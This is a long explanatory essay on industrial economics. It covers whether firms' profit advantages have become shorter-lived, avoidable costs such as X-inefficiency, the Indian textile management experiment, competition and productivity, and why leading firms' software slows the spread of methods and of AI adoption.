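The amount the efficient firm can spend on inspection also shrinks as its rivals learn to cut costs. If their costs fall from $10 to $8.50 and the price falls to match, even the $1 inspection costs more than the firm's remaining advantage. A protected firm may not face this pressure for years, and its managers may let other costs rise too. But it can lose its protection suddenly when a patent expires or a government opens the market.

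## Is competitive advantage becoming shorter-lived?

In his 1994 book *Hypercompetition*, the management scholar Richard D'Aveni argued that firms could no longer count on a patent, a brand or a cost advantage to protect their profits for years. In a passage that Lindskov (2021) quotes, he described innovative competitors who "move into markets easily and rapidly" and erode the advantages of large, established firms. He thought firms could still earn high profits, but only until rivals caught up with their latest move. If he was right, estimates based on data from the 1950s and 1960s, such as Mueller's, overstate how long abnormal profits last now.

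### What hypercompetition predicts

D'Aveni traced the change mainly to the 1980s and 1990s, when firms were replacing their products more often, governments were deregulating industries and opening them to foreign trade, and investors wanted quick results. In *Same as It Ever Was*, McNamara, Vaaler and Devers (2003) derived four predictions from his argument: abnormal profits should fade faster, more businesses should leave their industries, industries' sales and investment should become more erratic, and industries should have less room to grow.

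They illustrate the reasoning with 100 invented businesses that must choose a new technology every five years. Each time, 80 per cent make a choice that keeps their performance stable, and the rest move up or down. After ten years and two choices, 64 businesses have had stable performance throughout. If they had to choose every year, only about 11 would. To keep the number at 64, almost 96 per cent would have to preserve their position each time, so managers would need to become much better at choosing.

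### Shorter runs at the top

Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli provided some of the main evidence for D'Aveni's view. Their 2002 article covered 6,772 American firms in 40 industries over the 25 years to 1997. In *Schumpeter's ghost* (2005), they tested whether periods of superior performance had become shorter and concluded that competitive advantage had become significantly harder to sustain.

They compared firms' rankings within their industry over five years instead of estimating λ. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to sort the firms into superior, middle and inferior layers. A firm that ranked first, second, first, third and first would be in a different layer from one that never ranked above seventh, but in the same layer as one that was always in the top three. They then moved the five-year window forward by a year and sorted the firms again to see how long each one stayed in the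 superior layer.

Wiggins and Ruefli studied firms that stayed among the top performers for at least ten years in a row. According to Vaaler and McNamara (2010), in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?*, these firms made up about 8 per cent of the observations when performance was measured by return on assets, and 4 per cent when it was measured by Tobin's q. Over time, such firms became less likely to keep their position, and those that lost it became less likely to regain it.

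L. G. Thomas argued for a "hypercompetitive shift" in 1996, using the growth of companies' stock market values in 200 manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1991. He and D'Aveni later extended the research to 1950–2002, and Lindskov counts their 2009 article among the works that treat hypercompetition as normal. An Emory Report article about an earlier stage of Thomas's research describes falling entry barriers and the "dethronement of industry leaders". But the research covers only manufacturing, and growth in market value is indirect evidence of how long profits last.

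### No steady trend in λ

McNamara and colleagues tested the four predictions on individual lines of business within listed American companies from 1978 to 1997. They estimated λ at 0.67 and, assuming it changed by the same amount each year, put that change at 0.0001, with a standard error of 0.0004. Even at the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, λ would have fallen by only about 0.01 over 18 years. That interval is probably too narrow, because businesses go through the same booms and recessions and λ varied significantly from year to year, but λ showed no steady decline.

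Profits faded faster in the mid-to-late 1980s, and then the trend reversed. The share of profit differences due to stable features of industries, parent companies and businesses fell from 71 per cent in 1978–81 to 64 per cent in 1985–88, then recovered to about 68 per cent in the 1990s. McNamara and colleagues suggest that deregulation and freer trade disturbed markets temporarily. They also think that people tend to see their own time as unusually turbulent, and they quote management writers from the 1930s, 1950s and 1970s who said that change was accelerating.

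To test whether hypercompetition had affected industries where technology changes quickly, Vaaler and McNamara examined 2,309 businesses in 31 industries that spent heavily on research. The rate at which abnormal profits faded did not increase over time in these industries either. Abnormal profits faded slightly more slowly there than elsewhere, with a λ of about 0.71 compared with 0.66. Market leaders were no more likely to lose first place in the 1990s than in the late 1970s.

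The exception was a very small group of businesses whose return on assets was more than two standard deviations above their industry's average. Vaaler and McNamara calculated that in 1978 such a business had a 73.5 per cent chance of staying at that level for another year, but only 31.4 per cent by the end of the period. Part of this decline seems to come from changes in economic growth and inflation, which their model also includes. The time trend alone would lower the chance to about 42 per cent. The result is based on 218 observations, and they found no significant decline among businesses one or three standard deviations above average. Among all businesses with above-average profits, the chance of staying above average rose.

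Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2020) repeated this kind of test and also found that the durability of abnormal profits had remained stable.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly about which firms to study. Wiggins and Ruefli argued that only firms with long records of success can show whether lasting advantages are becoming rarer. Vaaler and McNamara replied that the economist Joseph Schumpeter, whose theory of "creative destruction" inspired the debate, expected innovation to affect established firms at every level of profit. Periods of exceptional profit could have become shorter while most firms' profits faded as slowly as before.

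The choice between ranks and profit rates can also affect the result. In a hypothetical industry, one firm earns 20 per cent on its assets every year and its rivals earn 10 per cent. Later, four of the rivals begin to earn about 20 per cent as well, and the five leaders change places every year. A method based on ranks could show that the original leader's period at the top had ended, even though it still earns 20 per cent.

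λ can also stay stable while its components change in opposite directions. McNamara and colleagues assumed the same long-run profit level for all businesses, so their λ combines permanent differences with temporary ones that fade. If half of the variation in profits is permanent and the temporary half has a λ of 0.34, their method gives 0.67. It also gives 0.67 if the permanent share rises to 63 per cent and the λ of the temporary part falls to 0.1. Their own figures are evidence against a change of this size, since the share of variation due to stable features was slightly lower in the 1990s than at the start.

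The findings depend on the period studied. McNamara and colleagues point out that anyone with data only for 1978 to 1988 would have seen competition intensify, and much of the early work on hypercompetition used data that ended in the 1980s or early 1990s. The period studied is a weaker explanation for Wiggins and Ruefli's result, since their data also ran to 1997.

Baaij and colleagues removed some of these differences by applying both methods to the same firms, 121 oil companies that appeared in *Fortune* magazine's lists between 1954 and 2004. They found that the performance patterns fluctuated, as McNamara and colleagues would expect, but around a downward trend. A study of one industry cannot settle the question, especially since governments took over many of the oil fields in the 1970s.

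### Faster fading and wider gaps

Gschwandtner (*Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US*, 2004) estimated a separate λ and long-run profit level for each company, so she could see whether the two changed together. She used a different sample for each of four overlapping periods so that she could include companies such as Microsoft that did not exist in 1950. The table shows projected long-run profit as a percentage above or below the norm for companies that started each period in the top, middle or bottom third.

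| Period | Companies | Mean λ | Top third | Middle third | Bottom third | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 88 | 0.22 | +15% | −6% | −34% | 49 |
| 1960–80 | 137 | 0.18 | +42% | −19% | −39% | 81 |
| 1970–90 | 101 | 0.02 | +43% | −27% | −61% | 104 |
| 1980–99 | 92 | 0.04 | +70% | −5% | −84% | 154 |

The mean λ fell almost to zero, which Gschwandtner interprets as stronger competition after the American economy opened to foreign trade. Yet the three groups finished in the same order in every period, and the gap between the top and bottom groups tripled. Many companies, rather than a few extreme ones, account for the wider gap. In 1950–72, only four of the 88 companies had projected profits more than 100 per cent away from the norm, but in 1980–99, 32 of the 92 did. Looking only at λ would therefore give the misleading impression that competition had become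 much better at equalising profits.

Neither change is as clear as the table suggests. An average λ of 0.02 is as hard to believe as Brazil's 0.01, because rivals can rarely build a factory or copy a product within a year. The average standard deviation of profits was also five times as high in the last period as in the first, an increase that Gschwandtner attributes partly to mergers. Gains and losses that appear in only one year's accounts lower λ even if competition has not changed. The share of companies with a negative λ also rose, from 22 per cent in the first period to 43 per cent in 1970–90, which pulled the average down. Short series bias all four estimates by similar amounts, so this bias cannot explain the fall.

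The gap may have widened partly because the median profit rate fell, since the gap is expressed as a percentage of that median. If the median fell from 6 to 2 per cent, the gap would be about 3 percentage points in both the first period (49 per cent of the median) and the last (154 per cent). Such a fall is plausible, because many small, unprofitable companies joined the stock market from the 1980s on. Even then, the gap in percentage points would not have narrowed, despite the large fall in λ.

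Gschwandtner also found that industry explained 21 per cent of the differences in long-run profit in 1950–72 and almost twice as much in 1980–99. McNamara and colleagues found that the stable effect of industry instead fell, from 11 per cent of the variation in 1978–81 to under 4 per cent in 1994–97. Their evidence is probably better, because Gschwandtner had only about 90 companies, and small samples with few firms per industry exaggerate the importance of industry.

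### Have leading firms become entrenched?

Other economists think advantages have become more durable. In 2020, Covarrubias and colleagues argued that dominant American firms had become entrenched and linked this to weaker enforcement of competition law, particularly after 2000. Rising markups seemed to fit this view.

Frank and Gao (2025), in *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits*, studied listed American companies from 1971 to 2022, excluding financial firms and regulated industries such as utilities. They measure profit after subtracting taxes and a charge for the capital tied up in a firm's assets, usually based on the ten-year government bond rate. The largest fifth of companies pulled further ahead of the median company in size and profit. Frank and Gao attribute this mainly to bigger savings on running costs and to falling interest rates, which helped large firms more than small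 ones.

But the companies at the top did not stay there longer. In both the early and the recent decades, about 30 per cent of those in the top fifth left the data within five years, or roughly 7 per cent a year. Among companies that remained, the chances of moving between size classes were also stable. High profits were much less durable than large size. Frank and Gao mention General Electric and IBM as companies that survived while their unusually high profits eroded. The advantage of being a large firm can therefore grow without the same firms enjoying it for longer.

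Frank and Gao describe exit as leaving their sample of listed companies, so their figure of 30 per cent can include companies that were bought by another company or taken private, as well as those that failed. If fewer large companies failed but more were bought by their rivals, the exit rate could stay the same while the surviving firms faced less competition. Stable exit rates are therefore evidence that large companies are not staying independent for longer, but weaker evidence that their markets are as competitive as before.

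The data on entry are also ambiguous. Far fewer companies joined the sample after 2000, which could mean that leading firms faced less competition from newcomers. Frank and Gao think it more likely that regulation made going public more expensive and that private firms could raise money more easily. A start-up that stays private can still take customers from a listed company.

### Do firms disappear sooner?

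Selection depends more on what happens to weak firms than on what happens to the leaders. McNamara and colleagues' data show that about 6 per cent of businesses disappeared in 1978 and about 15 per cent a year in the mid-to-late 1980s. The rate fell in the early 1990s but was back at 15 per cent by the end of the period. They found no meaningful upward trend, but their model holds the volume of mergers constant, so it would not count a rise in exits caused by mergers. Vaaler and McNamara found that exit rates were no higher in technology-intensive industries. Lindskov and colleagues found a small decline in firms' chances of survival, although abnormal profits lasted as long as before.

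None of these exit rates is specific to firms with low profits. Gschwandtner's bottom third is more relevant to selection, and its projected profits were furthest below the norm in 1980–99, when her estimates of λ were close to zero. Yet these firms survived long enough to produce the years of accounts that her method needs, so low profits did not quickly force them out, even in a period that D'Aveni considered hypercompetitive.

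## How can firms carry avoidable costs and survive?

Some firms with low profits last for decades even though they could cut their costs with the workers and machines they already have. Textbook theory assumes that firms minimise their costs, so it rules out such firms. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, recounts the "firestorm of criticism" that followed when the economist Harvey Leibenstein attacked this assumption in 1966.

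### X-inefficiency and organizational slack

Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that economists had concentrated on the smaller of two kinds of waste. They had studied the loss that arises when a monopolist overcharges and people buy too little of its product and too much of other things. Estimates of this loss were tiny, and one of the best known was 0.07 per cent of American national product. Leibenstein thought firms lost far more by making poor use of the inputs they had already bought. He called this X-inefficiency, the excess of a firm's actual costs over the lowest costs possible with its inputs and technology.

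Avoidable costs arise partly because an employment contract fixes hours and pay but rarely how hard or how carefully someone works. Managers also don't know exactly how much their factory could produce, and they can't always buy the skills they lack. This leaves people some choice over how much effort to make, and many make less when competition is weak.

Leibenstein's evidence included two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For many years, workers at one produced nearly twice as much as workers at the other, until new managers began to improve the worse refinery with the same workforce. He also collected results from advisers whom the International Labour Organization sent to factories in Asia and Israel. The advisers rearranged machines, controlled waste or changed how people worked, and without new capital they often saved more than a quarter of the labour, and sometimes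 of the plant, needed for each unit of output. Total costs fell by less where materials were a large part of the cost, and Leibenstein admitted that the factories might not be typical. When advisers returned to some factories in India and Pakistan, managers had gone back to the old methods.

In his model, a whole industry can settle above its minimum cost, because each firm tries less hard to save when the industry's average cost in the previous period was high. Suppose the lowest possible cost is $8 a unit, but each firm's cost comes to $4 plus 60 per cent of last year's average. If the average starts at $15, it falls to $13, then to $11.80, and settles at $10. The model assumes that each firm is too small to affect the others. If a firm that produced for $8 could expand freely, it would undercut the rest. The model explains why firms stop looking for savings, but not what prevents a more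 efficient firm from replacing them.

Richard Cyert and James March had described a related idea, organizational slack, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a firm as a coalition of people who stay only if it pays them enough. In the definition Suzuki quotes, slack is the gap between the firm's resources and "the payments required to maintain the coalition". If a firm takes in $60 million a year and could keep all its workers, managers, suppliers and investors for $54 million, it has $6 million of slack. It might spend that money on high dividends or generous wages, or keep it in reserve.

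A firm that runs its factory perfectly and holds $6 million in spare cash has slack but no X-inefficiency. A firm can also be X-inefficient without slack, if it needs all of its $60 million to pay its bills but better managers could make the same goods for $50 million. In a recession, the first firm can draw on its reserve for a while, but the second has to become more efficient or close.

### Does apparent waste serve someone?

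In 1976, Stigler attacked the idea of X-inefficiency, arguing that people who produce less than they could are usually getting something else they value. If workers take long breaks, the firm makes fewer goods but the workers have more leisure, and closer supervision might cost the owner more than it saves. According to the abstract of Leibenstein's *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978), Stigler considered X-efficiency an illusion, and really a matter of ignorance and mistakes.

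Leibenstein's 1966 article had already described people who accept higher costs in return for less pressure and better relations with colleagues. He claimed that firms do not minimise costs, and a manager who avoids a quarrel with the workforce at the owners' expense is an example. If every shortfall counted as somebody's choice, no evidence could show that a firm was inefficient. Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, concludes that Leibenstein and Stigler largely talked at cross purposes because they could not agree on definitions. Roger Frantz agrees with Perelman that Stigler presented no evidence against X-inefficiency.

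A firm whose costs are $1 a unit higher than its rivals' earns $1 a unit less, whether the money pays for leisure or for mistakes. But a cost that benefits someone, such as hand inspection that the firm's owners want, is likely to last longer than a mistake.

### Gaps between plants in the same industry

Differences in productivity suggest how much room firms have for avoidable costs. In *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, Syverson (2012) compared American plants within narrow industries, such as saw-blade manufacturing. He found that a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 in eight Danish industries.

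At equal input prices, a ratio of 1.92 means a saw blade that costs $10 to make at the better plant costs $19.20 at the worse one. If both plants sold their blades at the same price, their profit rates would be very far apart. Recorded profit rates differ much less. Those of the long-lived companies that Mundt and colleagues studied were on average only 5.8 percentage points from the median. Much of the measured productivity gap must therefore come from something other than avoidable costs. For example, the worse plant may pay lower wages, or the better one may charge higher prices and so only seem to produce more. Errors in the plants' census returns also widen the gap.

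Differences in product quality cannot fully explain the productivity gaps between plants. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) cites gaps of about two to one even in cement, block ice, white bread and oak flooring, which vary little in quality. Customers may still buy these goods from a less efficient plant because it is closer.

Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen measured one possible source of avoidable cost, poor management. They scored manufacturers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on how well they monitor production, set targets and reward performance. The average was 3.33 for 751 American firms, 2.69 for Indian firms and 2.67 for firms in Brazil and China. India had many more very badly run firms than the United States. Firms with higher scores tend to be more productive and profitable and to grow faster, but this correlation does not prove that the practices cause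 these results. Where wages are low, it may make sense for a factory to repair defects by hand instead of using a quality-control system.

### The Indian textile experiment

Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment at 28 plants belonging to 17 Indian textile firms to test whether better management improves results. These were large family firms, averaging about 270 employees and $7.5 million in yearly sales. A consulting firm spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. It then spent four months helping managers at a randomly chosen group of plants introduce practices such as regular maintenance and daily quality checks.

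Before the experiment, the plants held about four months' supply of yarn, some of which the managers did not know they had. Compared with the control plants, the plants that received help cut defects by about a third and yarn stocks by 16 per cent. Their output rose by about 5 per cent, although this result is less certain. The working paper version of *Does Management Matter?* put the productivity gain at 11 per cent, and the published version put it at 17 per cent in the first year.

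The working paper estimates the extra profit at about $230,000 a year, or 3 per cent of the average firm's sales. The owners would not show their accounts, so the researchers calculated this from the savings in yarn and labour and the increase in output. Owners mentioned yearly profits of $0.5 million to $1 million. The old methods therefore cost the firms the equivalent of about a quarter to a half of their profits, but the firms were still profitable and in no danger of closing.

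Stigler's argument does not fit these firms well. The owners directed the firms, so they were not bearing the cost of a hired manager's preference for an easier life. They also copied the new practices to their other plants, which they would have had little reason to do if the old methods had served their aims. The researchers think the owners had mostly not known about the practices or had underestimated their value.

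Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the control plants. Few practices had spread between firms. The firms were typically about 20 years old at the time of the experiment, so some plants probably did without profitable methods for almost three decades. Firms often said they had dropped practices because managers had left or directors lacked time. The lack of time partly supports Stigler, since good management takes time that owners may want for other things.

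NBER's *Does Management Matter?* explains that these firms survived partly because tariffs protected them from foreign competition. Better-run firms in India also struggled to grow. Bloom (2011) reports that members of the owning family held every senior post in the sample, so a firm could expand only as far as the family had men to run it. The firms that received help opened more plants within three years. Market share was therefore starting to move towards better-managed firms, as it must for selection to work, but family size limited this shift.

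### What happens when competition increases

Average productivity usually rises with competition, but the average alone does not show why. Suppose two mines each produce 8 tons per worker and two equally large ones produce 12, for an average of 10. The average rises to 12 if the two weaker mines close, which is selection, but it also rises to 12 if they stay open and learn to match the others.

Stephen Nickell's 1996 study of about 670 British companies found that productivity grew faster where firms had more competitors. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated With Competition?*, cites it as one of many studies that link competition to productivity, and says economists still disagree about why the link exists.

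Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz's 2010 review of research on competition includes one of the clearest examples of improvement inside existing businesses, the iron ore industry around the Great Lakes. The mines had faced no foreign competition in their home market for almost a century when Brazilian producers began to offer cheaper ore in the early 1980s. According to Schmitz's 2005 study, output per worker had changed little in the previous decade but then doubled within a few years. Most of the improvement came from changing work practices that had kept more people at the mines than were needed. Backus mentions a similar change at American cement plants, which renegotiated their work rules when imports rose in the 1980s. Stigler's argument fits better here, because the extra staff cost the mines money but gave people jobs.

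A monopolist keeps every dollar it saves, so economists had to explain why it would be less careful with costs than a competitive firm. Backus describes several models meant to explain this. In one, owners of competitive firms can judge their managers by comparing them with the managers of rival firms. In another, managers work harder because their firm might go bankrupt.

The threat of a takeover can also press managers to control costs. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied American states that passed laws to make hostile takeovers harder. At protected firms, wages rose, especially for white-collar workers, and productivity and profitability fell. Managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. The laws did not change competition for customers, so managers can let costs rise even when their firm has as many rivals as before.

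Backus used American census data on ready-mix concrete for 1982, 1987 and 1992 to distinguish improvement within plants from the closure of plants. Concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants compete only with others nearby, and Backus could compare hundreds of local markets within one industry. The census recorded output in cubic yards, so high prices could not be mistaken for high productivity. About a third of the plants disappeared between one census and the next, roughly 8 per cent a year, so selection could have removed many unproductive plants.

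Backus first checked whether the more productive plants had a larger share of output in more competitive markets. He then modelled each plant's decision to close, to estimate how much of the link between competition and productivity came from closures. Finally, he compared the whole range of productivity across markets, since closures should mainly remove the least productive plants. None of the tests showed stronger selection in more competitive markets. The plants themselves were more productive there, possibly because they specialised more and put more resources into management.

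Earlier research had found that less productive concrete plants were more likely to close, so selection operates in this industry. But Backus found that selection does not explain why productivity is higher where competition is stronger. Concrete is only one industry, and closure may matter more in industries where it is harder to change how plants work.

### How large a cost, and for how long?

| Case | Avoidable cost | How long it lasted | What reduced it |
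|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian refinery | Almost twice the labour per unit of output | Many years | New managers |
| Factories that received foreign advisers | Often over a quarter of the labour per unit | Unknown | Advice, though some factories went back to their old methods |
| Indian textile plants | About 3% of a firm's sales | Probably 20 years or more | Consultants, though the plants later dropped half of the new practices |
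| Great Lakes iron ore mines | About half the labour per ton | At least ten years | Foreign competition |

The labour figures exaggerate the extra cost these firms could bear. If labour made up a tenth of the better refinery's costs, using twice as much labour would raise total costs by only 10 per cent. The Indian estimate is more useful because it compares the cost with sales and profits. These firms show that a business can survive for decades with an avoidable cost of a few per cent of sales, at least when it has some protection from competition. The productivity gaps in narrow industries are much larger, but nobody knows how much of them firms could avoid.

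None of these costs ended because the firm closed, but researchers were unlikely to find cases where that happened. Advisers and experimenters can work only with firms that are still open, so their results cannot show how many similar firms had already failed. The evidence from concrete plants is stronger here because the census also covers plants that later closed.

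## Why do better methods spread slowly to lagging firms?

Nine years after the Indian textile experiment, few of the profitable new practices had spread to other firms. The economist James Bessen thinks copying has also become harder in rich countries, because leading firms now depend on large software systems they build themselves. In *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000* (2022), he writes that a top firm is less than half as likely to lose its place to a rival as it was in the late 1990s.

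### Competing on complexity

Bessen starts from a problem Friedrich Hayek described in 1945. No central planner can collect all the knowledge of what people want and what they can produce, because it is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. Large retailers have a smaller version of this problem. The owner of a single shop knows the local customers but must learn by trial which manufacturers make good products. A chain can share what it learns among its shops, but its headquarters tends to stock them alike and reacts slowly to local tastes.

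Walmart's software shares product and sales information between stores and lets each manager adjust to local demand. The software is modular, so adding a product or feature costs little. Walmart can therefore be very large and still offer great variety, which Bessen calls competing on complexity. He gives similar accounts of banks that use customers' transactions to tailor credit offers, and of carmakers whose vehicles depend on large software systems.

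Bessen (2023), in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, estimates that American firms spend about $240 billion a year on such systems. A rival could rent some of the parts from a cloud provider but would struggle to reproduce the combination of code, data, hardware and new ways of organising work. Leading firms used to license their technology more often, and employees who left to start their own firms took knowledge with them. Bessen says licensing and departing employees now spread knowledge much more slowly.

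One of his examples is Nuance, a speech-recognition company that could not compete with the systems of much larger firms. By his account in Schweizer Monat, Nuance retreated to niches such as health care, stopped growing, and became part of Microsoft after a takeover in 2021.

Bessen classifies 45 per cent of American industries, which account for 71 per cent of revenue, as software-intensive. He excludes industries that sell software and counts the rest if they employ more than 5,000 software developers or if developers make up more than 2 per cent of their workforce. A large industry can meet the 5,000-developer threshold through size alone, so the revenue figure probably exaggerates how widely his argument applies.

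### Are leading firms displaced less often?

*Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) ranks the firms in each industry by sales and measures the chance that one of the top four will no longer be in that group four years later. Becker's Hospital Review quotes Bessen's overall result in *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*, and the other figures in the table come from his 2023 article.

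| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving the top four within four years, all industries | Over 20% (about 2000) | About 10% |
| The same chance for banks | 14.9% (1990s) | 10.1% (2010s) |
| Market share of the four largest banks | 14% (1997) | 20% (2023) |
| Median time from a start-up's founding to its seed funding | 0.9 years (2006) | 2.5 years (2020) |
| Average time from first funding to acquisition | Just over 2 years (2000) | 6.3 years (2018) |

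If 20 per cent of leaders lose their place every four years, half will have lost it after about 12 years. At 10 per cent, it takes about 26 years. But the earlier rate of 20 per cent was a peak. According to Quartz's *Startups aren't disrupting industries like they used to*, displacement rose during the 1990s before it began to fall, so part of the decline may be a return to normal. The figures for banks compare whole decades and show a fall of only a third.

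To find the cause, Bessen and colleagues compared the top firms with the next tier. The gaps in acquisitions, research spending, lobbying and economies of scale did not change when displacement fell, but the gap in software investment grew greatly. They conclude that this investment explains most of the fall and that the relationship appears to be causal. They also found more displacement where markups were higher, which counts against treating high markups as a sign that leaders are secure.

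Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, similarly concluded that firms' own software accounts for most of the rise in American market concentration since 1980. He used instrumental variables, which are outside influences on software spending that should not affect concentration in any other way.

Jiang and Rubinton (2024), in *The Adoption of Non-Rival Inputs and Firm Scope*, find a smaller effect. Only about 3 per cent of firms in their Census data invest in custom software. A firm pays for such software once and can use it in every shop or factory it owns, so large firms benefit most. In their model of this choice, the fall in the cost of custom software after the late 1980s explains just over 20 per cent of the increase in the top 1 per cent of firms' share of sales.

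The two results are compatible. In the same model, the lower cost explains only about 20 per cent of the growth in custom software's share of investment. Firms bought most of the additional software for other reasons, and the 20 per cent does not include any effect of that software on concentration.

A review of *The New Goliaths* in the New York Journal of Books objects that a single cause is usually a poor substitute for an analysis of many. Frank and Gao also found contrary evidence on displacement, as the largest fifth of listed companies did not stay at the top for longer. Both findings could be right, because Frank and Gao looked at the whole stock market and Bessen looked at four firms in each industry. Bessen also ranks firms by sales, so a firm that kept its customers but lost its abnormal profits would still count as a leader.

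### Why laggards don't build their own systems

Using Census data for roughly the decade to 2018, Bessen and Wang (2024) found in *The Intangible Divide* that a few hundred firms accounted for over 90 per cent of the growth in investment in software and research. Most firms made no detectable investment in either in a given year. The share of firms that invested nothing grew, even though software has become much cheaper and more firms should be able to afford their own.

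Bessen and Wang think the leaders' investments discourage other firms from investing. Suppose a new system costs a retailer $10 million and adds $3 million a year to its profits. If the system stays useful for five years, it brings in $15 million and is worth building. If a larger rival is likely to offer something better after two years, the retailer's system would probably bring in only $6 million, and the retailer is better off not building it.

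Dollar General, a chain of small American discount shops, advertised online for 18 software developers between 2013 and 2018, while Walmart advertised for 4,131. Walmart's largest stores stock about 140,000 products and Dollar General's at most 12,000. If Dollar General added more, they would often compete with products Walmart already sells. It has instead opened many more shops than Walmart, often in rural towns where the nearest Walmart is far away. A firm can evidently do without the leader's method for years if it gives some customers another reason to shop there.

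In Bessen and Wang's regressions, firms invested significantly less when others in their industry invested more. They used changes in the tax treatment of research to test whether this was causal. It plausibly was, but the test covers research, not software. Their data also include only software that a firm records as an asset, so they miss software that firms rent or get free.

*The Intangible Gap*, by Xiaolan, Zhang and Zhang, found that smaller American firms invest disproportionately in intangible capital, and that the gap between small and large firms has tripled since the 1980s. This is compatible with a few hundred giants doing most of the spending, because small firms can devote a larger share of their budgets to intangibles and still spend less in total. Jiang and Rubinton found something similar for custom software. Firms with fewer sites were less likely to invest in it, but those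 that did spent a larger share of their investment on it.

### The best firms and the rest

Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019), in *The Best versus the Rest*, looked for slower imitation in productivity data instead of market shares. They used company accounts from 24 mostly rich countries and defined the frontier as the most productive 5 per cent of firms in each industry worldwide. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker at the frontier grew by about 2.8 per cent a year in manufacturing and 3.6 per cent in services, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 per cent among all other firms. Over those 12 years, the ratio of frontier firms' output per worker to that of other firms rose by about 30 per cent in manufacturing and 47 per cent in services.

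They then estimated how fast lagging firms catch up. In simplified form, the equation is

$$m_t - m_{t-1} = \delta\,(f_{t-1} - m_{t-1}) + \text{other influences}$$

Here *m* is the logarithm of a firm's productivity (its output relative to its labour and capital), *f* is the same measure for the frontier, and δ is the share of the gap that the firm closes in a year, which corresponds to 1 − λ for profits. This share fell by almost 30 per cent between the late 1990s and 2010–14, mostly before the financial crisis. If it had started at 0.10, for example, it would have fallen to about 0.07, raising the half-life of a gap from 6.6 to 9.6 years.

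Some of the widening could come from how the frontier is measured. Andrews and colleagues choose the frontier firms afresh every year, so if luck began to vary more from year to year, the top 5 per cent would pull further ahead even if no firm had a lasting lead. The gap still widened when they used three-year averages. In services, 55 per cent of frontier firms in 2011–13 had been at the frontier a year earlier, up from 48 per cent in 2001–03. Leaders had become somewhat more secure, though nearly half had not been at the frontier the year before.

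Prices are a harder problem because firms that charge more look more productive in revenue data. Andrews and colleagues corrected for markups and attributed less than a third of the divergence in services to markups. But their correction also infers markups from revenue data, a practice that Bond, Hashemi, Kaplan and Zoch criticised. Unrecorded spending on brands, training and better organisation also inflates measured productivity, just as it inflates returns on assets.

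*New Evidence on Intangibles, Diffusion and Productivity* (Corrado, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2021) found that productivity gaps widened more after 2000 in industries that use a lot of intangible capital. Bessen's argument predicts this pattern, but unrecorded assets could also produce it.

Slow market reform is probably a cause, alongside technology. The gap widened most in services where governments had done least to open markets to competition. Andrews and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of the widening in those services would not have happened if reform had gone as far as in telecommunications. In legal and accounting services, the gap grew by 3.8 per cent a year, and slow reform accounts for 1.7 percentage points of that.

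Weak firms also became more likely to survive. Andrews and colleagues found that firms more than ten years old that had lost money for at least two years in a row made up a growing share of the total, and that their average productivity fell. Bessen reports that American firms grew half as fast after 2000 as equally productive firms had in the 1980s and 1990s. If productivity is a fair guide to profitability, this would roughly halve *k*, the speed at which market share moves towards better firms in the replicator equation. Most studies that found no lasting trend in λ used data that end before 2000, so they could not have detected this slowdown.

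### Has knowledge stopped spreading?

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates asked which change could best explain the declining dynamism of American business. In their model in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism* (2020), two firms in each market compete to improve their technology. The lagging firm can catch up through its own research or by learning what the leader already knows. If its chance of learning the leader's method falls from 10 per cent a year to 5 per cent, its average wait to learn it rises from ten years to twenty. More markets then have one firm far ahead, and a firm that is far behind has less reason to keep trying.

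Akcigit and Ates (2023) fitted a model of this kind to the American economy and compared several possible causes. They concluded that a decline in the spread of knowledge from leading firms to laggards played the dominant role, according to their abstract as quoted by Jayakumar (2023) in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*

This conclusion depends on the model, which can rank only the causes included in it. Karahan and colleagues, for instance, trace the fall in the number of new firms to slower growth of the labour force, which is unrelated to copying. Akcigit and Ates present separate evidence that knowledge spreads less than it used to. But their model represents the rate of spread as a single number, which could have fallen because leaders use patents more aggressively, because their methods are harder to understand, or because fewer employees move to rivals. Bessen's software systems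 may be one of these causes, so his account and that of Akcigit and Ates may describe the same change.

### Is AI spreading the same way?

Bessen distinguishes software that anyone can buy from software that a firm builds for itself. Personal computers, packaged programs and the internet helped small firms overtake industry leaders, whereas the leaders' own systems now protect them. The strongest AI models are mostly like packaged software, because their developers rent them to almost any firm that pays. Firms can also run open models on their own machines, and these lag the best closed models by four months, according to Edwards and Emberson (2026). A leading firm therefore can't keep a good model from its rivals for as long as Walmart has kept its inventory system from competitors.

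Firms are taking up AI slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using it rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, based on the same Census question. If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, half of all firms will use AI in early 2031. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, half will use it around the end of 2029. Both dates are rough, since a small error in either survey would move them by a year or more. The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of the share of work done with it, because it counts a five-person shop the same as Walmart, and a firm where one employee drafts letters with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

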